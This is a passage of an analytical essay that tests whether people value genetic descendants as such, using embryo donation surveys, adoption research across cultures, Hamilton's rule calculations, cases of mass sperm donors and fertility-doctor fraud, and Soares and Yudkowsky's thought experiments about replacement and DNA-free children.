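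Someone who wanted only to raise children would have no reason to prefer discarding an embryo to donating it, since they wouldn't raise the child either way. A wish to help another couple would then be enough to make them donate. Patients who would rather discard the embryo must object to donation itself, and the obvious reason is that strangers would raise their genetic child. If so, these patients do care about genetic parenthood, but their concern leads them to have fewer genetic descendants.

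The concern probably resembles parental love more than a desire to spread genes. A parent who wants to protect a child may prefer that the child never exist rather than grow up where the parent can't look after it. Selection could have produced this protectiveness, as it could have produced men's unease about having children they don't know.

If the genetic tie matters, patients who used donated eggs or sperm should be more willing to give their embryos away. In Boston, 19 per cent of them agreed with donating to another family, compared with 11 per cent of other patients. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The comparison is also imprecise, because a woman who used donor sperm may still be the embryo's genetic mother.

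*Kin or Research Material?*, a study of Norwegian couples, provides more suggestive evidence. The couples thought of their frozen embryos mainly as a chance of pregnancy, not as life in a freezer, and most preferred giving them to research to discarding them. But when they discussed donating them to other people, they spoke of "our genes" and "our child" instead of cells. If they had firmly believed that every embryo is a child, research would have troubled them at least as much as donation.

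### Other reasons for keeping or discarding

Some patients refuse to donate because they may want to use the embryos later, and a fitness maximiser could refuse for the same reason. This explains much of the Boston survey, where 82 per cent favoured storing embryos for future attempts. But among Lyerly's patients who were certain they wanted no more babies, only 16 per cent were very likely to donate. The possibility of later use also can't explain why so many of the patients who gave up storage discarded usable embryos.

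Legal worries seem to matter to a minority. In Boston, 32 per cent said they might be more willing to donate if they understood the legal implications, while 48 per cent disagreed. Only 6 per cent worried about the expense, and 6 per cent about medical tests.

Indecision is more common. Duke Health cites earlier studies in which up to 70 per cent of patients who had finished having children put off the decision for five years or more. Storing embryos for five years costs between $1,750 and $5,000 at the usual American fees. Zimon and colleagues offered free counselling to 103 patients, and eight accepted. The clinic later offered it to everyone with stored embryos, and 20 patients accepted after about 14,000 invitations. Of those 20, nine kept their embryos in storage at the clinic, six discarded them, and none gave them to another couple. The sample is small and self-selected, but counselling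 does not seem to have revealed a hidden willingness to donate.

Clinics' rules prevent some donations that patients want to make. In *One size does not fit all*, Barishansky, Devine and colleagues (2024) surveyed 337 American patients who had been interested in donating embryos when they had IVF. Of these, 230 had given embryos to someone else and 75 had discarded them. Their final choice was linked to whether they had been unable to complete a donation and to how they felt about someone else raising their genetic child. In *Donation of surplus frozen pre-embryos to research in Israel*, Raz, Amer-Alshiek and colleagues (2016) studied 12 women at a Tel Aviv clinic who had given embryos to research. These donors would rather have given the embryos to infertile women, but the law did not allow it.

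Someone who believes that an embryo is a person should find discarding it worse than donating it, so this belief alone can't explain why patients discard so many. Other beliefs count against donation. When Gilbar and Tamir asked 286 Israeli patients for their reasons, the most common one for refusing to donate, given by about 39 per cent, was that genetic siblings might unknowingly form a couple. A quarter cited religious law, and 21 per cent did not trust others to raise their biological children.

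Yet 62 per cent of the Israeli patients said they would consent to donate. Most of them had no children, so they may have found it easier to sympathise with childless couples than to imagine having spare embryos. When Gilbar and Tamir asked them to compare the options, only 35 per cent preferred donating embryos to discarding them.

Stated willingness to donate embryos varies between countries, from 13 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in Australia to 52 per cent in Switzerland and 75 per cent in Sweden. Gilbar and Tamir list Israel, Switzerland and Sweden among the countries where embryo donation is illegal or unregulated, so many of the most willing patients were asked about something they could not do. The differences may also be real. Either way, we can't infer from the Boston data that parents everywhere would rather discard an embryo than let strangers raise the child.

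Women also seem to feel differently about eggs and embryos. *In-vitro metaphors*, a study of IVF patients in Portugal, cites research in which egg donors mostly thought they were giving away a cell, whereas embryo donors were more likely to think of a potential child. Egg donors and IVF patients are different women, which may explain some of the difference. But a child from a woman's donated egg carries as many of her genes as a child from her donated embryo, so relatedness alone can't explain the difference. A couple make an embryo because they hope to raise the child, and they may already have its full siblings at home.

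## Adoption: raising children who are not kin

Sperm and egg donors have genetic children whom other people raise. Adoptive parents do the opposite, spending years of work and a good deal of money on a child who may be no more closely related to them than a stranger. Adoption should therefore appeal to someone who wants to raise a child, but not to someone who wants only genetic descendants.

In his Discover article, Pinker lists adopting unrelated children, along with contraception, among the habits he calls a recipe for "genetic suicide". Evan Eisenberg reports in *The Adoption Paradox* that the biologist Richard Dawkins considers adoption a double loss, because adopters fail to add to their own descendants and also help a rival's child. This fairly describes a fertile couple who adopt a stranger's baby instead of having another of their own. But a couple who can't conceive don't give up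 a child of their own by adopting, and a woman who takes in her orphaned niece is helping a relative rather than a rival.

### Who adopts

Eisenberg, writing around 2000, gave an estimate that 4 per cent of Americans were adopted, as no official figures existed. Hewlett et al., citing a 2002 source, report that 2 to 4 per cent of American families have an adopted child, and that step-parents and genetic relatives account for slightly more than half of adoptions. The number of children in adoptive families has fallen since then.

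Segal, Li and colleagues (2015) report in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?* that 59 per cent of recently adopted children were biologically unrelated to their adopters. This is compatible with the previous figure because step-parents are also biologically unrelated to the child. If both figures described the same year, relatives would carry out about 41 per cent of adoptions and step-parents at least 9 per cent. The rest, slightly under half, would be the kind that Pinker and Dawkins have in mind.

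People usually become step-parents by forming a relationship with a child's mother or father. Segal and colleagues therefore class the care of stepchildren as mating effort, meaning something people do to win or keep a partner. A man who adopts his wife's son may have more children with her as a result, so he may not lose any fitness. Part of their evidence is that young Israelis who travelled abroad after military service received more money for the trip if they had a stepfather than if they had a stepmother. They infer that men use generosity to stepchildren to keep their partners, but a child with a stepfather usually lives with its own mother, who may have provided the money.

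Infertility is the usual reason for adopting a child who is related to neither parent. Eisenberg's wife, for example, had her ovaries and uterus removed because of cancer shortly before their wedding, and the couple adopted a girl from China more than a decade later. Segal and colleagues say that American adopters tend to be childless or older.

One survey result appears to count against this. According to Creating Family's *Should you combine bio kids and adopted kids in the same family?*, American women in the National Survey of Family Growth who had given birth were as likely to have adopted as those who had not. However, the women who had not given birth presumably include many too young to have considered adoption, so the adoption rate may be much higher among older childless women. Some mothers also become infertile after a first child. Even so, a fair number of adopters already had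 genetic children. Fathers were four times as likely to have adopted as mothers were, probably because more men than women live with a partner's children.

Infertile couples may also adopt to meet social expectations, not only to care for a child. Gibson (2009) notes that people often describe the childless as materialistic and selfish, and parents as loving, likeable and hard-working. Some adoptions may therefore be evidence that people want status, one of the rival hypotheses in the earlier table.

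### An aunt and her niece

Hamilton's rule shows when adopting a relative pays. Suppose that a girl has lost her parents and that her mother's full sister could adopt her. The aunt is related to the girl by 1/4 and to any child of her own by 1/2. If adoption would raise the girl's chance of surviving by 0.6, the aunt gains

0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

If looking after the girl means the aunt has 0.2 fewer children of her own on average, she loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the adoption raises her inclusive fitness. If she has 0.5 fewer, she loses 0.25 and would leave more copies of her genes by refusing. She breaks even at 0.3 fewer. The formula c < r × b gives the same answer if we treat the aunt as helping her late sister, with r = 1/2 and b = 0.6.

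The table gives the break-even cost for other children, assuming that adoption always raises survival by 0.6.

| Child | Relatedness to adopter | Gain | Own children the adopter could give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger full brother or sister | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Niece, nephew or grandchild | 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| First cousin's child | 1/16 | 0.0375 | 0.075 |
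| Unrelated child | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grandmother past menopause can have no more children, so adopting a grandchild raises her fitness unless it harms her other descendants. For a younger adopter, the effect depends largely on what would have happened to the child otherwise. If an orphaned girl's grandmother would have taken her in anyway, adoption by her aunt might raise the girl's chance of survival by only 0.05, and it would then lower the aunt's fitness if she had more than 0.025 fewer children as a result. In a rich country an orphan will almost certainly survive whoever raises her, so an American woman who adopts her niece and has one fewer child as a result is probably losing fitness too, although critics of the fitness-maximising view usually mention only unrelated children.

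The niece is also unrelated to the aunt's husband. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* argues that in-laws with no genes in common may still share a genetic interest in the next generation. For instance, a husband who welcomes his wife's niece may be able to count on his wife's family when his own children need help.

An infertile couple who adopt an unrelated child don't give up any children of their own, but Eisenberg points out that they use resources that could have gone to relatives. Suppose the same time and money would have allowed the woman's sister to raise one more child. The woman's relatedness to that child would have been 0.25, half her relatedness to a child of her own, so by adopting she loses the equivalent of half a child. In modern conditions the loss is probably much smaller, because an aunt's savings are more likely to pay for her nieces' education than to lead to another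 niece. Infertile couples who adopt therefore usually give up little fitness, and we can't infer much from their choice about how they value it.

### Adoption on Pacific islands

On some Pacific islands, adoption is many times more common than in the United States. Eisenberg reports that adopted people made up 27 per cent of the population on Bellona in the Solomon Islands, 31 per cent in Maat in Vanuatu and 52 per cent on Kapingamarangi in the Caroline Islands. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in 1976 that such societies disprove kin selection, because so many children grow up away from their closest genetic relatives.

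In a classic 1980 paper, the anthropologist Joan Silk examined the ethnographic record for Oceania. According to *Adoption, Fostering, and Parental Absence in Vanuatu*, she found that most adoptive and foster parents were close relatives of the child. This answers Sahlins, because kin selection implies that people will, other things being equal, prefer to raise children who are related to them, not that nobody will raise another person's child.

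On a small island, a couple who chose a child at random might well pick a relative, so Silk needed to know how often chance would produce this. Eisenberg reports that adopters and adoptees were more closely related than chance would predict, first in Silk's data from Oceania and then in her data from the Arctic and West Africa. Silk also found that adoption moved children out of families that had too many, and that families with both biological and adopted children tended to leave less land to the adopted ones. We would expect all three results if adoption generally serves the adopters' inclusive fitness.

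Adoption on these islands also differs from adoption in the West. Rauchholz, in *Demythologizing Adoption*, describes Chuuk in Micronesia, where between 10 and 90 per cent of an island's people may have been adopted, usually by very close kin. The children keep their biological parents and in effect have two sets. This kind of adoption separates care from genetic relatedness much less than a Western adoption by strangers does.

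*Adoption, Fostering, and Parental Absence in Vanuatu* partly confirms Silk's findings with interviews from 2019. The interviews covered 282 children aged 3 to 11. Forty-eight lived with neither biological parent, and 42 of those lived with relatives. But the children living away from their parents had an average of 1.74 siblings, compared with 2.61 for the others, so families no longer seem to send children away because they have too many. Family size has fallen since the fieldwork Silk drew on. Parents now more often leave children with relatives because the couple have separated or gone abroad for seasonal work such as fruit picking.

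Kinship doesn't explain every case. Only nine of the 48 children were formally adopted, and three of those nine lived with non-relatives. Elsewhere, families have taken in unrelated children to work on the farm or to form an alliance with another household. Eisenberg adds that a Greek or Roman man without a son would adopt one, often an adult, to carry on the family's cult and inherit its wealth. Such adopters wanted an heir or a worker, and may not have wanted a child to care for.

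Childlessness also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines* (Damas 1983) finds that adoption on Pingelap Atoll clearly rises and falls with the rate of childlessness. On Namoluk, by contrast, an earlier researcher found more adoption than in the Chuuk lagoon, even though people on Namoluk were more fertile, and attributed it to how kin there generally treat one another.

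Historical Taiwan is a harder case for kin selection. Families there adopted some girls as future wives for their sons, which meant that an unrelated girl would eventually bear the family's genetic grandchildren. *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan* (Mattison, Seabright and colleagues, 2018) found that biological daughters were more likely to die than either group of adopted girls, and that girls adopted as brides were more likely to die than girls adopted for other reasons. This is the reverse of the order one might expect if parents took the best care of their own daughters and the next best care of the girls who would bear their grandchildren. Biological daughters may have suffered because they competed with brothers whom their parents strongly preferred, in which case the parents' wish for sons outweighed their interest in their daughters' survival.

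Silk concluded in 1990 that adoption in Western societies does not fit kin altruism. Her work on Oceania therefore removes many adoptions from the evidence against fitness-seeking, but not adoptions by unrelated Westerners.

### How adoptive parents treat their children

People who wanted genetic descendants might still adopt to please a spouse or avoid disapproval, but they would probably do as little as possible for the child. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* gives a more careful prediction from kin selection, that parents will do more for the children more closely related to them if caring for each child demands the same of them and brings the same benefits.

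Evidence on stepchildren seems to support this. Segal and colleagues cite estimates that stepchildren are 40 times as likely to be physically abused as children who live with their biological parents, and that their risk of being killed by a step-parent is up to 100 times higher. Gibson observes that, on a strict reading of the theory, unrelated adopted children should fare even worse, because a stepchild at least lives with one genetic parent.

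Adopted children generally do much better than this. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared types of family using the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, a large American survey. Adoptive parents gave their children more resources and were more involved in their schooling than parents in other families, partly because they had higher incomes and more education. After adjusting for these advantages, the sociologists found that adoptive parents invested about as much as biological parents overall, and more in some shared activities, such as playing games and building things. They suggested that adoptive parents try to compensate for the missing biological tie and the stigma attached to it.

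Selection of adoptive parents could produce the same result. Adoption agencies turn away applicants who seem unsuitable, and people who don't much want children rarely apply, whereas biological parents include people who had a child by accident.

Comparisons between families can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a third of parents would spend 5 hours a week playing with a genetic child, a third 10 hours and a third 15, that every parent would spend 20 per cent less time with an adopted child, and that only the parents in the 15-hour group adopt. The average genetic child then gets 10 hours a week and the average adopted child gets 12, although every parent would favour a genetic child.

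Comparing adopted and genetic children within a family avoids much of this problem, since the same parents raise both. Gibson studied parents who had at least one of each, expecting them to favour the genetic child, but found that they invested more in the adopted one. The adopted children were also more likely to have been arrested, to have received public assistance and to have needed treatment for addiction or mental illness. Gibson concluded that the parents helped whichever child needed help most, rather than favouring children because they were adopted.

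In American Time Use Survey diaries from 2007 to 2018, however, parents with both adopted and biological children spent less time each day with the adopted child, including less time alone together. Census data show a smaller difference in private schooling, with parents sending either all their children or none in 90 per cent of cases. Where they treated siblings differently, the adopted child was less likely to be the one at private school. These results are compatible with Gibson's, because parents who spend a little less time with a child on an ordinary day may still pay for a lawyer or a clinic when the child is in trouble.

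Even siblings differ in age and in when they joined the family. Segal and colleagues reduced this problem by studying "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age who grow up together. Of their 135 pairs, aged about six on average, 41 consisted of an adopted and a biological child. Parents in these 41 families described the adopted child as having more unfavourable traits, but rated the two children equally on favourable traits. Segal and colleagues read the unfavourable ratings as support for kin selection. But the adopted children may really have been more difficult, perhaps because of what had happened to them before adoption, in which case the ratings would reflect the children's behaviour and not a preference for kin.

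Some studies do find that parents spend less on children who aren't genetically theirs. In one that Segal and colleagues cite, American families with biological children spent 5 per cent more on food than families with adopted, foster or stepchildren, after adjusting for the number of children. This again compares different families. The Vanuatu data have a similar problem. Of the children living with neither parent, 40 per cent rarely or never did their home reading, compared with 15 per cent of those living with both. Carers may have neglected these children, but the reason for the move also seems to matter. Children who had left home because of a crisis scored an average of 56 out of 100 in their exams, while those who had moved for schooling or because their parents had found work elsewhere scored 79.

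American parents favour their genetic children over adopted ones only slightly, if at all. A parent's relatedness is 1/2 to a genetic child and zero to an adopted one, so a parent who cared only about genetic descendants would give the adopted child just enough to look like a decent parent. That parent would not spend more on the adopted child when the child got into trouble.

### What couples do before they adopt

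Most people who adopt because of infertility first wanted a biological child. Eisenberg is baffled by couples who go through repeated, gruelling rounds of fertility treatment before seriously considering adoption. He says he and his wife avoided this only because they had always known that treatment could not help them.

IVF is expensive and exhausting. A woman has the same hormone injections and operation as an egg donor, and may have to repeat them if she doesn't become pregnant. Many couples still choose IVF before adopting, which suggests that they want a genetically related child.

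The earlier calculation used a 20 per cent chance that a man who wanted to raise children would choose years of treatment over adoption. That may be too low. An adoption agency may refuse a couple or keep them waiting for years, and the child may no longer be a baby. A woman may also want to be pregnant. A couple who cared only about raising a child might therefore reasonably try IVF first. If we raise the 20 per cent to 50, the man's motive is slightly less likely to be genetic parenthood than raising children, instead of about twice as likely.

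Choices between treatments are better evidence, because they leave out the difficulties of adoption. When a man has very few healthy sperm, a clinic can inseminate his wife with a donor's sperm, which requires fairly little of her. It can instead inject one of his sperm into each of her eggs, but she needs injections and an operation so that the eggs can be collected. Either way, she becomes pregnant and the couple raise the baby from birth. The main advantage of the second treatment is that he is the genetic father. Many couples choose it, and it's hard to see why they would if they did not care about genetic parenthood. Segal and colleagues also note that the most common form of assisted reproduction is IVF in which the child is related to both parents.

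But most of these couples do not insist on having a genetic child. Many women who can't conceive with their own eggs accept a donor's, as the thousands of births from donated eggs in Spain show. Others adopt. They seem to want both to raise a child and to be its genetic parents, and when they can't have both, they often settle for raising a child.

The genetic tie also seems to matter less once the child arrives. Segal and colleagues describe a 1995 comparison by Susan Golombok and others of families formed through IVF, donor insemination, adoption and natural conception. Parents who had used fertility treatment were warmer and more involved with their children than parents who had conceived naturally. Adoptive parents were much like those who had used treatment, though adoptive mothers were less warm than mothers who had used IVF. Parents in the treatment and adoption groups had all gone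 to great trouble to have a child, so selection distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts comparisons with natural conception. In a later study of 21 families with children from donated embryos, who are genetically related to neither parent, researchers found no difference in parenting quality from IVF families. That sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

### How a stranger's child comes to be loved

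Eisenberg and his wife met their daughter in a hotel conference room in Wuhan. They had picked out the prettiest of nine babies as theirs and were shocked when someone handed them a different one, who had ringworm and a bad chest and didn't babble or smile. He writes that four days later they were in love with her.

He offers an evolutionary explanation for this. Human babies are helpless for so long that parents need an unusually strong and lasting urge to nurture them. But many babies used to die at birth, and a mother who bonded instantly might have grieved for months and delayed her next pregnancy. Selection therefore favoured women who became attached gradually, while holding and feeding a child. A woman who does this with someone else's baby will become attached to it too. Among foragers, the baby in a woman's arms was usually her own or a relative's, so the drive to nurture could depend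 on the baby's face, cries and smiles, without any means of identifying its parents.

Other animals also care for unrelated young. Big Think describes 18 cases in which chimpanzees adopted infants whose mothers had died. Eisenberg reports that harbour seals on Sable Island in Canada often adopt lost pups. DNA tests disproved biologists' guess that neighbouring seals were relatives and that females therefore tended to adopt kin. So at least some adoption can arise without human culture.

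Eisenberg raises a good objection to his own explanation. If people will love any baby left with them, selection should have favoured parents who abandoned their infants at other families' caves, and then an instinct to reject strange infants. Something like this did happen in robins, which evolved to recognise and throw out the young that cowbirds leave in their nests. But a cowbird loses little by leaving an egg, whereas a human mother who gave away her baby would already have carried it for nine months and would be risking its life. A family that found a baby at their cave would also know it was not theirs and could decide whether to take it in. Foundlings may therefore have been too rare, and too easy to refuse, for selection to produce an instinct to reject them.

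His grandparents also puzzle him. They already had genetic great-grandchildren, yet they doted on his daughter at least as much and bragged about her more. A frustrated wish to be parents can't explain this, but affection that responds to the child can, since they too had held her and watched her smile. They may also simply have been happy for their grandson.

Adopting couples fill in forms and submit to an agency's inspection long before they meet the child, so contact with the child does not explain why they look for one. Wright's account of contraception relied mainly on love of sex and love of the resulting children. Adoption is fairly strong evidence that many people also want to raise a child before they have one, because no pregnancy compels them to become parents.

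Adoption is much weaker evidence that people in general are not seeking fitness. If 3 per cent of American families have an adopted child, and slightly under half of adoptions are by people who are neither relatives nor step-parents, then about 1.5 per cent of families have adopted an unrelated child in the way Pinker means. If two-thirds of those adopters were infertile, which is a guess, only about 0.5 per cent of families adopted an unrelated child when they could have had another of their own. Those families very probably weren't trying to maximise their genetic fitness, but their choice is little evidence about the other 99.5 per cent. Contraception and the shortage of sperm donors involve far more people.

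An infertile adopter may also have had a way to have genetic children. Eisenberg's parents suggested that he hire a surrogate to bear his genetic child, but his wife found the idea abhorrent and he did not pursue it. He admits that the prospect of dying without passing on his genes had unsettled him, but says that this was easy to forget once they had adopted. He seems to have had some wish for a genetic child, but to have put his wife's feelings first and to have minded less once he had a daughter to look after.

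## Whether anyone wants genetic descendants as such

Some men have gone to far greater lengths than Eisenberg to have genetic children. In his Discover article, Pinker treated the fertility doctor, the Nobel sperm bank's donors and "other weirdos" as exceptions. These few cases don't show that people in general pursue fitness, but if even one of these men wants descendants as such, then a human mind can have that goal.

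The Nobel laureates who donated sperm are doubtful examples of people who want genetic descendants as such. A laureate may donate because he thinks the world needs more clever people, in which case he should be equally pleased if the women choose another laureate.

### Doctors who used their own sperm

DNA tests have exposed several fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context*, an article in a Dutch law journal, lists such cases among the abuses discovered in the Netherlands. Another Dutch legal article, *Schadevergoeding preconceptionele fout* (2023), cites press reports about the dozens of children fathered by the doctor Jan Karbaat and about the children of a gynaecologist in Zwolle.

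We can mostly only guess at these doctors' motives. A doctor might have wanted descendants, enjoyed the secret, or used his own sperm because a donor had failed to turn up. A commenter on *Deprecated* wondered whether one such doctor had entered the profession to do this, or had chosen a respectable career and then noticed the opportunity.

Tekofsky had offered that doctor as an example of someone who optimises for fitness. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that such doctors fell far short of maximising it, even in a generous sense of the word. None lobbied or bribed colleagues to use him as their only donor. None that Gwern had read about spent any money on having more offspring or gave up any comforts of a doctor's income, although a few million dollars in savings could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Gwern rejected human incompetence as an excuse because a doctor only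 had to write a cheque.

Tekofsky answered that schemes such as bribing colleagues might have exposed the doctors, which seems right. She had also assumed that surrogacy was mostly illegal, as it is in much of Europe. Gwern's point therefore applies best to American doctors who were still working when commercial surrogacy became available. They could legally have had more children through surrogacy without endangering their secret, but they did not pay for it. They may still have wanted some genetic children, but not enough to pay for more when they already had many.

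### Donors with very large families

By March 2023, the Dutch donor Jonathan Meijer had put the number of his children at 550. That month a foundation for donor-conceived people and one of the mothers took him to court. Their summons, Stichting Donorkind's *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023), gives their side but quotes many of his statements.

Meijer donated at 11 Dutch clinics. An analysis for the health ministry found at least 102 children from his clinic donations between 2007 and 2017, when the profession's limit was 25 children per donor. He told a newspaper that if a clinic asked whether he donated elsewhere, he said no. He also donated to Cryos in Denmark and advertised on Facebook and several websites. The foundation accuses him of telling prospective mothers that he had only a few donor children.

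Nobody knows the total. The foundation estimates that Meijer made about 200 donations to Cryos, that each filled 15 straws (the doses in which a bank sells sperm), and that 15 per cent of straws led to a child. This gives 200 × 15 × 0.15 = 450 children from Cryos alone, but only if customers bought and used every straw. Meijer guessed 40 to 50, which is closer to the average of 25 per donor that the bank's director once gave.

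Meijer said he had already achieved a lot in life and wanted to do something that wasn't just for himself. He liked the idea of the children and parents forming something like a big family, and he agreed that an urge to reproduce played a part. In March 2021 he said he would consider stopping only if he found a partner. According to the foundation, he had been in a relationship since the previous summer, and he was still donating that December.

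In April 2023 the court found that he had deliberately misinformed parents, and it banned him from donating to new ones. DW reports that his lawyer said he just wanted to help couples who could not conceive.

Meijer did much of what a fitness maximiser would do. A commenter on *Deprecated* had imagined a man who faked his way past the sperm banks' criteria, donated as often as possible and used a dozen false identities. Meijer lied to clinics and went by several names. But he let the women pay for his travel, and nothing in the summons suggests that he hired a surrogate or recruited his male relatives. He also told the court about a "private donor environment" where all his children could contact him, according to NL Times' *Sperm donor who fathered 550 children calls actions a "whole new concept" in court*. He said he regularly visited many of the parents, which takes time he could have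 spent fathering more children.

Robert Albon, an unlicensed sperm donor in the UK who calls himself Joe Donor, claims to have fathered more than 180 children in about 12 years. The English judge Sir Andrew McFarlane (2026), in *Re N (Paternity: Unregulated Sperm Donor)*, calls the claim uncorroborated. Albon has said that he wants to help create life, according to the BBC's *Judge's sperm donor warning over man who 'fathered 180 children'*. McFarlane also summarises the findings of two other judges. Mr Justice Poole found that Albon was running a business for profit and had tried to control five of the six mothers whose cases the judge knew in detail. In an earlier case, the other judge found that Albon had applied to be declared a child's father mainly to support his immigration position.

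Albon received £100 for a first donation for the child in McFarlane's case, which failed, and a £150 gift card for a second. A man trying to maximise his genetic fitness might well charge a fee if it didn't put women off. But he would be unlikely to take mothers to court over parental rights, since lawsuits are likely to scare away future recipients. He would also be unlikely to ask for the child to take his name, as Albon did in one case, because a child carries the same genes whatever its surname.

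### Men who pay for more children

Gwern's argument depended on the doctors' having spent nothing. It does not apply to some very rich men.

Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, says he has more than 100 children from sperm donation. He also has six with three partners. In СТВ's *Павел Дуров сообщил, что у него есть более 100 биологических детей*, he says he began about 15 years earlier, when a friend who could not conceive with his wife asked him to donate. He carried on anonymously because good donors were scarce. He has since stopped, though clinics can still use his frozen sperm.

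Durov now offers to pay for IVF for women under 38 who use his sperm, according to Мой ГОРОД's *Миллиардер Павел Дуров предлагает женщинам бесплатное ЭКО со своей спермой*. Lenta.ru's *Сперма внесенного в список террористов миллиардера Дурова осталась доступной для ЭКО* (2026) reports that a Moscow clinic was still advertising free treatment in July 2026.

This is close to what a rich fitness maximiser would do, because the women raise the children themselves. But Durov could do far more of it. His fortune is nearly $17 billion, and American surrogacy costs foreign clients up to $200,000 per child, so one per cent of his fortune would pay for about 850 more children.

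Durov also wants to encourage other healthy men to donate sperm. Someone trying to maximise his own genetic descendants would keep quiet about the donor shortage, since every new donor competes with him. Correio Braziliense's *Bilionário, fundador do Telegram quer deixar herança para mais de 100 filhos* (2026) reports that he wants all his children to inherit, but only after 30 years, so that they learn to rely on themselves. He evidently cares what sort of people they become as well as how many there are.

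The price for surrogacy comes from *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation mainly about Xu Bo, who runs a Chinese video game company. The company has said on social media that he has more than 100 children by American surrogates, but a representative told the reporters that much of what they described was untrue, without saying which parts. People who attended a 2023 court hearing in Los Angeles said Xu told the judge he hoped for about 20 American-born children. He wanted boys, whom he considered superior, to take over his business one day. Several of the children were living with nannies nearby, and he had not yet met them. Posts on social media accounts linked to him mentioned "50 high-quality sons", according to Fortune (2025).

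Another executive, Wang Huiwu, had ten girls using donated eggs and aimed to marry them to powerful men, according to people close to his company. The head of a chain of fertility clinics told Long and colleagues that he turned away a businessman who wanted more than 200 children at once and was speechless when asked how he would raise them.

Xu therefore did what Gwern said the doctors never did. He seems to want genetic heirs, since he could have adopted, as childless Romans did. But by these accounts he wanted sons to run a company, and Wang wanted daughters to make alliances. Someone who wanted only descendants would choose whichever sex was likely to produce more grandchildren.

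### Telling the motives apart

A man with a hundred donor children might want to have descendants, outdo other men or help childless couples, or he might feel compelled to donate. We cannot tell which from his total, but we could from his answers to certain offers. The table shows how we would expect a man with each motive alone to respond.

| Offer | Wants descendants | Wants status | Wants to help | Feels compelled to donate |
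|---|---|---|---|---|
| He can donate more, but nobody will ever know how many children he has | Accepts | Not interested | Accepts | Accepts |
| He can donate where there are already plenty of donors | Accepts | Accepts | Not interested | Accepts |
| He can pay surrogates to have his children, from a single sample | Accepts | Accepts | Not interested | Not interested |
| His brother can donate in his place | Accepts, if he can't donate himself | Not interested | Accepts | Not interested |

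Some of what these men have done resembles the offers in the table. Many of the women Meijer misled could presumably have found another donor, so a wish to help them doesn't explain why he lied to be chosen. Durov's appeal for more donors suggests he wants to help, but he could also have offered free IVF with any healthy man's sperm. Xu accepted the third offer, which leaves descendants and status as possible motives. The first offer would separate the two, but Xu's case doesn't, because his company advertises his hundred children.

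In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some men who spread their genes as widely as they can are really trying to beat the competition. The case against Meijer offers some support for this. The foundation cites a newspaper report that mass donors compete over who can father the most children, and Meijer published his running total on Facebook. But he also said he had received a lot of new requests after The New York Times wrote about him, so a man who wanted only descendants might have sought publicity too.

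Motives can also change with practice. In the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Alex Flint observed that many people start adult life wrongly believing that they ultimately value money, but come much closer to doing so by the end. A donor who begins by helping a friend and then keeps a tally might similarly come to care about the tally. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may really care, at least a little, about propagating their genes. As far as is known, Meijer and Xu could be among them, though neither has behaved as if that were all he wanted.

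### An offer to be replaced

Because real motives are mixed, Soares tried to isolate the wish for genetic fitness with a thought experiment. Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that promotes your genes' inclusive fitness as much as those atoms can. If you cared only about fitness, this would be almost the best offer you could get. Soares expects his readers to find it abhorrent.

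A man may fail to have more children because he lacks money, skill or willpower. These limits can't explain why he would refuse the offer, because his replacement would spread his genes as well as anything made from his atoms could. If he refuses, he must value something besides the spread of his genes, such as his own life.

Soares adds that he would eagerly accept a similar offer if his replacement pursued what he would want on full reflection. This is meant to show that people don't refuse merely because they would die. But he says he would accept partly because he expects that replacement to bring him back, so the two offers differ in more than the replacement's goal.

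PashaKamyshev, a commenter who rejects nearly all of Soares's argument, answered that soldiers do die for the benefit of their families. Some may well raise their inclusive fitness by doing so. But a soldier who dies for his children loves them, and he would probably not be consoled to hear that something would make a great many copies of his genes after his children were dead.

The offer is a flawed test because it makes people choose between descendants and survival. Someone who wants descendants very much might still want to live more, so refusing shows only that a person doesn't put descendants above everything else. One could instead offer to make a hundred children from a person's cells, find them good homes and never trouble that person again. Turning that down would be much stronger evidence of indifference to descendants, or of some objection to having them. The IVF patients who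 discarded their spare embryos faced a small version of this choice.

Martin Randall objected that such questions can't reveal what anyone is optimising for. In our culture, saying that you would die to spread your genes is likely to lower your fitness, so a fitness maximiser would also say no. Flint replied that people can still ask themselves the question privately. Randall thought even this might not help, because people are imperfect liars and a maximiser might do best by deceiving himself too. If he is right, we should give more weight to what people do when being honest wouldn't harm them. Very few single men visit sperm banks, though they could do so without telling anyone.

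Soares also asked a less drastic question: would you trade your enjoyment of beautiful sights for a kind of reasoning that served the same role in your fitness, but better? Tekofsky replied that people refuse because the proposal sounds like brain surgery, and because pleasure helps regulate their moods, which is useful for fitness. She thought most single people would agree to meet a perfect partner who would die if ever exposed to fine art. They probably would, but they would be giving up art for love, which is another proxy for fitness.

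PashaKamyshev said he would consider losing the enjoyment in return for ten more children, provided they were his wife's, she had them painlessly, and there were enough resources to give them a good start. He seems to want a large family more than most people do, but he also wants to spare his wife pain, and a fitness maximiser would gladly have the ten children with somebody else.

### Children without DNA

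In the second thought experiment, a new treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens their healthy life without changing their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have the treatment, and that it would become ubiquitous once people trusted it. They conclude that people like having children and families but do not care about propagating their DNA.

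This case is meant to separate love of a child from an interest in the child's genes, because the child benefits but the DNA is lost. The two are ordinarily hard to tell apart, since whatever saves a genetic child's life also saves the parents' genes.

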